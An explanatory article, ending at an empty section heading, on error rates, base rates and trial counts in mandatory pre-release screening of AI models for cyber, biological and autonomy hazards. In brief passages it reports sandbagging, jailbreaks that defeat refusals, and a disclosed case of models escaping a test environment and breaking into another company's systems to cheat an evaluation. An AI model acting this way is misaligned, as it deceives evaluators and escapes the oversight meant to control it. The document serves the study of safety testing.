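# Error rates and re-testing in mandatory pre-deployment screening of AI models for hazardous capabilities

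## What capability screening tests and how its errors are named

Capability screening is the testing of AI models, before release, for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. The abilities at issue concern attacks on computer systems, the making of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and long stretches of technical work that a model carries out without human direction. A screen is a test, or a set of tests, whose result settles whether a developer may release the model, must test it further or must add safeguards. A hazardous model is one that has a capability at or above the level that the rule-maker names as dangerous, and every other model is benign. (A benign model in this sense may still invent facts or insult its users.)

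A screen produces a false alarm when it flags a benign model and a false clearance when it passes a hazardous one. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) describe the harm each error can do. A missed capability can lead to a release with grave consequences. An overly strict test holds back useful models and can also reduce trust in testing, so that people discount correct alarms.

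As of December 2026, much of government testing before release still depends on the developer's consent. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2 provides for a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly rules out licensing and preclearance, though a bill of November 10 would make such reviews compulsory. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord six technology chiefs signed with Trump in September is also voluntary, and that Congress has no clear consensus on what a law should contain. The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2. It can evaluate models before release, restrict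 access to them and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Australia plans to require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) found no draft legislation, thresholds or start date in the announcement.

### What a capability test looks like

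A cyber test is commonly a capture-the-flag task, a format from human hacking contests. Testers give the model software with a security flaw and hide a short string of text, the flag, where only someone who exploits the flaw should be able to reach it. The model solves the task if it submits the string.

Biological tests range from written questions to experiments with people. In an uplift study, novices attempt a task with or without a model's help, and the difference between the groups measures how much the model adds. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts had to write a protocol for viral recovery (instructions for producing live virus in a laboratory). Those who worked with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet. Odds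 are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% in the other group.

To assess autonomous action, testers give the model a real technical task to work on without human help. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, cites the example of RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. Testers score the model relative to human experts' solutions.

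A refusal test sends harmful requests to the version of the model that customers will use and counts how often it declines. A capability test tries to find out what the model could do if it didn't refuse. Some developers keep versions with reduced safety restrictions for this purpose, because even people with few resources can get round refusals, either with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safety training) or with a little further training. A tester who scores a refusal as an inability may underestimate what the model can do, which makes false clearance more likely.

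Capability is also distinct from misalignment, a model's failure to behave as its developers and users intend. CSIS points out that a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if the person giving the orders is malicious.

### One screening, from submission to decision

Suppose a government agency must decide whether a developer may release a model. The agency worries, as in Gekker and colleagues' running example, that programmers with no security training who work for critical infrastructure, such as a power utility, might attack their employer's systems with an AI's help.

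Before anyone runs a test, the agency has to decide what would count as dangerous. In the example, the critical ability is lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others on the same network. One possible threshold is doing this with a high chance of evading standard security software. Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle the threshold at the design stage, because a dispute over it is far more damaging after the results are in.

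The agency then picks tasks to stand in for the real attack. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains how results on such tasks bear on the real attack. Testers list the ways harm could come about, concentrate on the easiest, and infer that a model that cannot manage those is very unlikely to manage the rest. Both errors can arise from a poor choice of tasks, and running the same tasks more often does not correct them. If the designers overlooked the easiest route, a hazardous model can fail every task and be cleared. If the tasks are easier than the real attack, say because the practice network has no working defences, a benign model looks hazardous.

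Once the developer has submitted the model, the testers turn to elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. They write better prompts, connect the model to tools, let it compute for longer or train it further. Too little elicitation produces false clearances, which are hard to spot from outside because poor prompting and a weak model give the same low score. A model may also perform below its ability when it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, put evaluations that withstand sandbagging among the most urgent needs. Conversely, testers who use more skill or computing power than a utility's programmer could muster may flag a model that is harmless in that programmer's hands.

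Because a language model's output varies from one run to the next, the testers then give it each task several times and count the successes. Chance can make the count too high or too low. Extra runs reliably reduce this error, but not errors caused by a badly chosen task or a carelessly written prompt.

Testers score a flag as either right or wrong, but a model can submit the right flag without using the ability being tested. It may reproduce a solution from its training data or, if the solution was not there, find a description of the flaw online. In both cases the testers credit it with discovering a flaw when it has only reused a known one, which can lead to a false alarm. Cutting off internet access prevents the online lookup but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers are online. Conversely, a faulty task that rejects correct answers hides a capability.

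Cheating is harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment, broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. Scores obtained this way do not measure performance on the intended tasks, but the break-in was itself strong evidence of cyber capability.

The testers then compare the model's score with a cut-off, which need not be set at the threshold. An agency that fears false clearances more than false alarms can set the cut-off lower, as a safety margin, so that it also flags models scoring somewhat below the dangerous level. The agency will then catch more hazardous models but also stop more benign ones. Unless the test itself changes, moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

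The mandate determines what happens after a model is flagged. In the industry practice that the Frontier Model Forum describes, screening often runs in stages. Developers first compare the new model with earlier ones, which takes few resources. If it scores consistently below a model that the developer already considers safe, it may need no further testing. Models that this comparison cannot clear are tested on particular bottlenecks, such as laboratory skills, and a model that overcomes every bottleneck may go on to a simulation of a large part of the attack. Developers may send too many models on to the next stage rather than too few, because an early false alarm leads to one more round of testing, whereas an early false clearance ends the process.

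A clearance that was correct when it was issued can become outdated. Some developers are trying to test snapshots from training instead of the final model, which the Forum says is not yet reliable, and outsiders keep finding better prompts and tools after release.

### The names of the errors

If we knew whether each screened model had the hazardous capability, we could sort the results into four cells. The letters stand for numbers of models.

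| | Model is hazardous | Model is benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Screen flags it** | correct alarm (a) | false alarm (b) |
| **Screen passes it** | false clearance (c) | correct clearance (d) |

Sensitivity is the share of hazardous models that the screen flags, a/(a + c). Specificity is the share of benign models that it passes, d/(b + d). The base rate is the share of hazardous models among all models screened, (a + c)/(a + b + c + d).

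The predictive value of a flag is the probability that a flagged model is hazardous, a/(a + b). The predictive value of a clearance is the probability that a cleared model is not hazardous, d/(c + d). People easily confuse the first with sensitivity, which is the probability that a hazardous model is flagged. An official deciding what to do about a flagged model needs the predictive value, which changes with the base rate.

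The likelihood ratio of a screening result is the probability of that result for a hazardous model divided by its probability for a benign one. For a flag, this equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). For a clearance, it equals (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity. If a screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18 for a flag and 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, for a clearance. Neither ratio depends on the base rate of hazardous models.

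In practice, nobody knows for every model whether it has the capability. Testers can estimate sensitivity by running the test on positive controls, which are models already known to have the capability, and counting how often the test detects it.

In papers on capability tests, a model "fails" when it does not show the dangerous ability, so a model that fails the tasks passes the screen. The statistical names for errors can also confuse readers, because they depend on the null hypothesis, the claim that a test sets out to reject. A Type I error is the rejection of a true null. If the null is "the model is benign", a false alarm is a Type I error and a false clearance is a Type II error. Some papers instead take "the model is hazardous" as the null, which makes a false clearance the Type I error.

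There is a decent case for reversing the null hypothesis, so that a model is presumed dangerous, because this puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety, as an inability argument also does. But if some papers reverse it and others don't, a 5% limit on Type I errors restricts false alarms in one paper and dangerous releases in another. Comparing error rates between papers therefore requires checking which null hypothesis each one uses.

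### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Sensitivity and specificity are common terms in medical screening, where a patient in a simple case either has the infection or does not. Capability is a matter of degree, so a screening threshold is a point on a continuum.

Almost all screening errors that come from chance involve models near the threshold. Suppose a rule-maker calls a model hazardous if its true success rate on some task is 50% or more, and the screen flags any model that succeeds in at least 10 of 20 independent attempts. A model with a true rate of 10% will set off a false alarm in about seven of every million screenings, while a model with a true rate of 45% will set one off in 41% of screenings. A model with a true rate of 90% will get a false clearance less than once in a million screenings, while a model with a true rate of 55% will get one in about a quarter of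 screenings.

A figure such as "95% specificity" therefore depends on both the test and the models it was tried on. The same test will look nearly perfect on models far below the capability threshold and poor on models just under it. A developer who validates a screen on old, weak models learns little about how it will perform on the next strong one.

Chance and other sources of error both matter more near the threshold. The AI Security Institute holds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold, because doubts about the proxy tasks, sandbagging and the threshold itself begin to matter. When results are far below the threshold, even a large measurement error would not change the verdict.

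A false clearance at 55% lets through a model barely more capable than one the rule would permit, so the most common chance errors may be among the less harmful ones. Bad elicitation can cause more serious errors, because it can make a model far above the threshold look far below it.

Second, unlike a disease, a capability depends on who is using the model and with what resources. CSIS compares the harmful outcome to a gate and the user's resources to a ladder. A novice, a trained expert and a state programme start with ladders of different lengths, and the model adds rungs. Whether the user can reach the gate depends on both the ladder they start with and the rungs the model adds.

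The biological evidence is consistent with this. The novices in the uplift study wrote better protocols, but a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing the multi-stage work itself. That trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for later ones. By contrast, in work from August 2026, expert researchers with specially tuned models and access to DNA synthesis tested nearly 300 AI-designed genomes of viruses that infect bacteria and recovered 16 viable viruses.

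A model may lack a dangerous ability with today's tools but have it with next year's, and two models together may be able to do what neither can do alone.

A definition of "hazardous" needs to specify the user and the budget. A workable definition, with invented figures, might be that a model is hazardous if a programmer without security training, given one month and $10,000 of computing, can use it to cross a defended network unnoticed in at least half of all attempts. If the specified user were an intelligence service instead, a model previously classed as benign could be classed as hazardous, which would raise the base rate even though no model had changed.

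## How the rarity of hazardous models changes what a result means

Suppose an agency screens 200 models in a year, and four of them are hazardous, a base rate of 2%. If its screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it will flag, on average, 3.6 of the four hazardous models and 9.8 of the 196 benign ones. Only about 27% of the 13.4 flagged models are hazardous, even though the screen wrongly flags just 5% of benign models.

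If 40 of the 200 models are hazardous and the screen stays the same, most alarms are right.

| | 4 hazardous in 200 | 40 hazardous in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 3.6 | 36 |
| False alarms | 9.8 | 8 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 27% | 82% |
| Correct clearances | 186.2 | 152 |
| False clearances | 0.4 | 4 |
| Share of clearances that are right | 99.8% | 97.4% |

False alarms come only from benign models, so when a large majority of models are benign, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, shows the same arithmetic with student essays. Its hypothetical detector catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, the detector correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so about 16% of its flags are correct. If AI wrote half of the essays, 95% of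 the flags are correct.

### The calculation in odds

The number of correct alarms is the number of hazardous models times the sensitivity. The number of false alarms is the number of benign models times the false-alarm rate, which is one minus the specificity. Dividing one by the other gives Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

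The prior odds that a model is hazardous are the number of hazardous models divided by the number of benign ones, here 4/196, or 1 to 49. A flag from this screen has a likelihood ratio of 18, so the posterior odds are 18/49, or about 0.37, which is a probability of 0.37/1.37, or 27%. A flag is fairly strong evidence, but its likelihood ratio would have to exceed 49 for a flagged model to be more likely hazardous than benign.

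How much more follows from the same rule. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applied it to the tools that American courts use to predict violent re-arrest before trial. If π is the base rate and α the share of flags that should be right, the likelihood ratio must be at least

α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

At a base rate of 2%, the likelihood ratio must be 49 for half the flags to be right and 441 for 90% to be right. A screen with 90% sensitivity reaches 441 only if its false-alarm rate is 0.9/441, or about 0.2%, which is one twenty-fifth of the rate in the example. Better sensitivity hardly helps, because even a screen that caught every hazardous model would have a likelihood ratio of only 20 if its false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, and 29% of its flags would be right.

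If the scores of benign and hazardous models follow two bell curves of equal width, the agency could get 90% of alarms right by raising the cut-off alone, but sensitivity would fall from 90% to about 43%. It would then clear, on average, 2.3 of the four hazardous models instead of 0.4. Rescaling the scores would not help, because Pollanen proves that any transformation that keeps the cases in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each cut-off unchanged. The agency needs a test that separates the two groups better, or further evidence from a different test.

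This is an old problem in mass screening. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) cites a 2003 review of the polygraph by the US National Research Council. The council concluded that even a polygraph as good as its vendors claimed would be useless for screening populations with few liars, because it would produce so many false positives.

Whether a predictive value of 27% is too low depends on what a flag leads to. Pollanen takes "more likely than not" as a benchmark for detaining a defendant, and also counts how many people a court must detain to prevent one offence, which is one divided by the predictive value. By that measure, the agency would hold back 3.7 models for every hazardous one it stopped. A flag is therefore a poor basis for a ban, but it is a good basis for further review, since only 13 or 14 models would need it instead of 200, and the odds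 that any one of them is hazardous are 18 times higher than before screening.

### Why almost every clearance is right

That 99.8% of clearances are correct is weak evidence that the screen works, because the figure is high mostly due to the rarity of hazardous models. With four hazardous models in 200, an agency that cleared every model without testing would be right 98% of the time. With the same specificity, the figure would be 98.9% for a screen that caught only half of the hazardous models and 98.1% for one that caught a tenth of them.

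Passing the screen lowers the probability that a model is hazardous from 2% to about 0.2%. But the agency should expect 0.4 false clearances a year, or one every two and a half years. With 40 hazardous models, it should expect four a year, although the share of clearances that are correct falls only from 99.8% to 97.4%.

A percentage of clearances also counts every model equally, even though all the harm that the screen fails to prevent comes from the few hazardous models it wrongly clears. Some of these errors cannot be undone. A developer who releases a model with open weights publishes its numerical parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. If the model is closed, an agency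 that discovers the error can at least ask the developer to switch it off.

The public learns more from the number of hazardous models missed per year, or the share of hazardous models missed, than from the share of clearances that are correct. The first two figures are harder to obtain because they require an estimate of the screening's sensitivity.

### How many models the law would cover

The example assumed 200 models and a base rate of 2%, but neither number comes from a real mandate.

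Laws on advanced AI mostly determine which models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Most requirements of California's law, SB 53, apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These laws do not require models to pass a capability test before release, but a mandate that did would probably start from a similar threshold.

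Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that were, the latest from mid-2025, and 22 more that it cannot rule out. For many of these, the developer published too little to calculate the compute directly, so Epoch inferred it from benchmark scores. On models whose compute Epoch knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

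CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which also relies on Epoch's data, gives a lower count for a later date, May 2026. It lists three models above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between the two lines. But Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 below 10²⁶ and Claude Opus 4, speculatively, above it. Anthropic's Mythos is not among the three either, although CSIS says the White House began to consider government review before release because of the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Either the count is missing large models or a model with that ability took less compute than the American line. Developers know their own figures, and *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that they will.

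Forecasts point to rapid growth in the number of models trained with large amounts of compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and projected 165 by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306. For models above 10²⁶ FLOP, they projected 81 by the end of 2028, with a range of 45 to 148. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios for 2030 ranged from 61 to 528.

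These are running totals, but an agency's workload depends on the number of new models each year. Kumar and Manning's central figures imply about 36 new models a year above 10²⁵, and Epoch's imply nearly 70 a year above 10²⁶ in the late 2020s. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed just over 40 assessments in total by May 2026. Two hundred a year is therefore a high figure, unless the mandate counts every variant of a model separately.

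Screening fewer models wouldn't change the predictive values, because they depend on the proportion of models that are hazardous, not the number screened. But with 15 models a year and the same 2% base rate, the agency would screen a hazardous model only about once every three years on average, and it would raise at least one false alarm in roughly half of all years. Officials could go a long time without learning whether the screen catches hazardous models.

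### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using training compute to find models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise says compute is most useful as an initial metric. A compute threshold is therefore a crude test applied before the screen, with its own sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratio.

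If developers released 2,000 models in a year, five of them hazardous, an agency that screened them all could expect 4.5 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only 4% of its alarms would be right. Suppose instead that the agency screened only the models above a compute threshold, and that these were 200 models, including four of the five hazardous ones. The threshold would keep 80% of hazardous models and about 10% of benign ones, a likelihood ratio of about 8, which would shift the odds that a screened model is hazardous from 1:399 to 1:49. These are the same odds as in the original example, so 27% of alarms would be right, and the agency would screen a tenth as many models.

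However, the filter misses one of the five hazardous models each year, and the agency never tests it. The screen misses another 0.4 a year on average, so most of the hazardous models that get through were never tested. The filter and screen together catch 3.6 of the five, or 72%. An agency that published only its screen's sensitivity of 90% would leave out the model that the filter misses.

The filter also leaves models that are harder to screen, because it mostly removes weak models, which the screen would easily have passed, and keeps benign models closer to the dangerous level. If specificity among the remaining models were 90% instead of 95%, false alarms would double to 19.6 and the share of alarms that are correct would fall to 16%.

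A compute threshold could miss some hazardous models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. Biological models are the obvious candidates. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a paper from the AI developer Cohere, notes that President Biden's 2023 order set its general threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP but used 10²³, a thousandth of that, for models trained on biological sequence data. Better data and more efficient methods can also give a general model the same ability with less compute, and CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that the EU's compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

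Brookings reports the worry that some developers will deliberately stay just below 10²⁶ FLOP, or arrange their business to stay under the revenue limit. Governments may also add exclusions. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, people familiar with the White House's plans for cyber vetting told Politico that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software.

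Rule-makers can still catch some hazardous models that fall below the compute threshold. The European Commission may designate such a model as posing systemic risk, and the provider must then wait six months and bring new evidence before asking for a reassessment. Michigan's pending bill uses a threshold of $5 million spent on a single model instead of a FLOP threshold, which CSIS reads as an attempt to catch cheap but capable models like DeepSeek-R1. A lower threshold of this kind catches more hazardous models but also sends many more benign ones to screening.

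As training methods improve, models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP become more capable. A larger share of the models above a fixed threshold at that level should therefore be hazardous, but more hazardous models should also appear below it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews to keep the threshold effective. One option is to tie it to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, which would give an agency a steady workload. But a model does not become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one, so a threshold that rises with the frontier will eventually exempt models with the same abilities that once made frontier models worth screening.

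### The case that hazardous models are no longer rare

The 2% base rate is more open to challenge than the number of models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that once-hypothetical risks are now documented. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed external databases without authorisation. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first succeeded in 2025 at expert-level cyber tasks, which usually require ten years of experience. The report also says that models outperform PhD-level experts at open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting in biology and chemistry.

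If a mandate covers only the 15 or so models nearest the frontier, and eight of them are hazardous by its definition, the prior odds are 8 to 7. The same screen now gives 7.2 correct alarms and 0.35 false ones, so 95% of alarms are right. Clearances are less reliable, because about 0.8 of the 7.5 models cleared, or roughly one in nine, are hazardous. Critics who expect mandatory screening to give developers too many false alarms are assuming that hazardous models are rare. If hazardous models are common, the stronger objection is that the screen clears too many of them.

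Hazardous models may also not stay rare for long. AISI gave open and closed models 70 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also ran models through simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as a closed model from November 2025. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If that lag holds, an ability that only one closed model has in January will be available in open models before the end of the year.

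However, AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later open model that AISI tested with CAISI, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. The most advanced ability was still concentrated in a few models.

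A high score on these tests also does not establish that a model is hazardous under a mandate. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and AISI says its cyber results support no inference about other capabilities. In biology, better answers and protocols have not yet given novices a clear advantage in the laboratory, at least in the trial of mid-2025 models.

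The base rate therefore depends on which models are screened and where the dangerous level is set. If a screen covers every model above 10²⁵ FLOP and sets the dangerous level beyond what today's best models can do, 2% may be too high. For a cyber screen that covers only frontier models and sets the level near expert performance, 2% looks too low. An agency that tests for several dangers needs a separate base rate for each, and the most common type of error may differ between them.

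### Working with a range

An agency that does not know the base rate can calculate its results over a range and see whether its decision would change. For the screen in the example:

| Base rate | Alarms that are right | Clearances that are right | False-alarm rate needed for 90% of alarms to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 27% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 49% | 99.4% | 0.5% |
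| 10% | 67% | 98.8% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 82% | 97.4% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 90.5% | 10% |

A rough estimate of the base rate is often enough. With a likelihood ratio of 18, an alarm is more likely right than wrong if the prior odds exceed 1 to 18, a base rate of about 5.3%. Officials who want alarms to meet that standard need only agree on whether the base rate is above or below 5.3%, which is easier than agreeing on a number. If they can't, the rule should not let a single alarm block a release.

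The agency can in principle also estimate the base rate, π, from its own alarms. The share of models it flags equals 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π), so π is the flagged share minus 0.05, divided by 0.85. The expected 13.4 alarms in 200 models give the correct 2%. But the number of alarms can easily vary by three or four in a year by chance. Ten alarms would imply a base rate of zero, and 17 would imply about 4%. The method also assumes that the agency knows the test's sensitivity and specificity. If the true false-alarm rate were 7% and the agency believed it was 5%, most of the estimated base rate would be due to that error.

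### Models from one family

The analysis so far treats the 200 models as independent, but developers often train several products from one base model, and those products share much of its ability. Epoch therefore counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by further training V3, as one model. A mandate that counted releases would count them as two. A variant can also exceed California's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold when its base model did not, because the threshold includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

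When a model belongs to a known family, the agency should start from what it knows about that family rather than from the general base rate. If it has good evidence that a model is hazardous, a lightly modified successor probably is too, and if the successor passes, the agency should first question the test. If the prior odds are 9 to 1 that the successor is hazardous, there is still a 49% chance that it is hazardous after the example screen clears it. A benign predecessor is weaker evidence that its successor is benign, because new training usually adds ability.

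Screening errors also cluster within model families. If a prompt format suppresses one model's performance, it may well suppress its relatives' performance too. If ten hazardous models each have a 10% chance of a false clearance and the errors are independent, the chance of five or more false clearances is about 0.16%. If the ten instead belong to two families of five, and all members of a family get the same result, the chance is 19%. The expected number of false clearances is one in both cases, but in the second the agency usually makes none and occasionally makes five or ten.

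*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) discusses the usual formula for the chance of at least one false alert in mass surveillance, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which assumes that the n people are independent. If the error rate q is held fixed, positive dependence normally lowers this chance because the false alerts bunch together, although Pollanen expects it to raise the chance. For 20 benign models and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the models are independent and 19% if they form four families of five, with identical results within each family. In the second case, however, each false alarm holds up five models.

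Related models also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation between its members' results. With 200 models in families of five and a correlation of 0.8, the agency has the equivalent of about 48 independent cases. Its estimate of the base rate is therefore about half as precise as one from 200 independent models.

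## How many trials a clean result needs

The example screen's 90% sensitivity has so far been an assumption. When a test consists of repeated attempts at a task, an agency can calculate the test's sensitivity from the number of attempts.

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the agency calls a model hazardous if p is 5% or more, and clears any model that fails all 20 attempts. A model with a success rate of exactly 5% will be wrongly cleared 36% of the time.

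The agency can also start from a clean result and work out which success rates would have made it unlikely. By the rule of three, after n attempts without a success, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate p is about 3/n. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications.

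For 20 attempts, the rule gives a limit of 15%, and the exact limit is 13.9%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for evaluating AI, reports this limit for an evaluator that raised no false detections on 20 components. The result counted as safe because the protocol had fixed a tolerance of 20% in advance. With a tolerance of 10%, 20 components without a false detection would not have been enough.

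The upper limit is not an estimate of the success rate. If all rates are assumed equally likely at the start, the average rate after 20 failures is 4.5%; another common "neutral" starting assumption gives 2.4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such assumptions can lead to conflicting advice, and that using the upper limit out of caution can backfire in later decisions. Drug regulators apply the rule of three to side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. If an agency ranked models with clean results by their upper limits, the least-tested model would be at the top.

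The calculation also assumes that the testers searched well. When a medical study reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. In a capability test, p is the model's success rate under the testers' elicitation. If that elicitation is poor, a long run of trials without a success puts a tight upper limit on p, but the model could succeed more often under better elicitation.

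### Why a 1% success rate can matter

Even if a model succeeds only once in 100 attempts on average, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Repetition is useful if the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked and loses little when it fails. Some cyberattacks meet these conditions, unless failed attempts alert the defenders, but a laboratory procedure that takes weeks does not, because each failure wastes that time.

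The number of attempts an attacker can make determines how many trials the testers need. Suppose the agency wants to catch any model that gives an attacker an even chance of success within 100 attempts. Such a model has a success rate of about 0.7% per attempt, and keeping false clearances below 5% takes 433 clean trials. With the same thresholds, the testers always need about 4.3 times as many trials as the attacker has attempts.

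This assumes that attempts are independent. An average success rate of 1% could also mean that the model always succeeds against one network in 100 and never against the others. Retrying against the same network would then be pointless, but an attacker willing to target any network could try 100 of them. Testers would need many different tasks rather than many runs of a few.

Risk also grows with the number of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of an undesired output for each test query, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to a much larger number of queries. This uses more information than a count of failures, because a query that nearly produced the output raises the forecast. The forecast assumes that later queries resemble the test queries.

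### Which rates a clean result can rule out

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful output. To keep false clearances below 5%, testers need 299 independent prompts if the harm rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. AdvBench, a widely used collection, has 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful output on it 59.4% of the time. Seven of the eight collections that Kaur reviewed have enough prompts for a harm rate of 1%, but none has enough for 0.1%, since the largest has 2,100.

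Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. With 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.07 when the given rate is 1% and 0.77 when it is 0.1%. If the initial probability that the model has the higher rate is 2%, a clean result would lower that probability to 0.15% in the first case and about 1.5% in the second.

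Kaur concludes from this that if testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials, no clean result can even halve the odds for harm rates below about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that for dangers that rare, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

The boundary depends on the budget, on how far the odds have to move (which Kaur ties to the cost ratio) and on the choice of half the dangerous rate as the comparison. Kaur chose half because a 50% reduction is the most common claim in developers' safety reports. A benign model in a capability screen may succeed at a much lower rate than that. If it never succeeded, testers would need only about half as many trials to shift the odds by the same amount.

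Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed harm. At a rate of 1% and 520 prompts, it carries 1.4 times as much evidence. But Kaur acknowledges that both results favour the safer hypothesis here, because the more dangerous model should have produced about five harmful outputs and the safer one two or three. The comparison does not mean that a clean record would outweigh a proven failure.

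The specific percentages depend on harm rates that Kaur assumed, guided by published estimates. Kaur ran none of the collections on a model. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the laboratory of a security vendor that may benefit from the paper's preference for skilled attacks over fixed benchmarks. Anyone can check the arithmetic, though, and Kaur doesn't claim the mathematics is new.

For capability tests, a success settles one question that failures cannot. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a completed task proves the model can do at least that much. But if the mandate defines hazardous as a success rate of 1% or more, one success does not prove that the model is hazardous, and a rule that demands a perfectly clean record will stop many benign models. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one success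 in 299 trials. The agency can reduce these false alarms by allowing a few successes, at the price of a longer test. All three designs below hold false clearances to 5% at a rate of 1%:

| Successes allowed | Trials | False alarms for a model at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% |

The closer benign models come to the threshold, the longer the test has to be.

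### What counts as one trial

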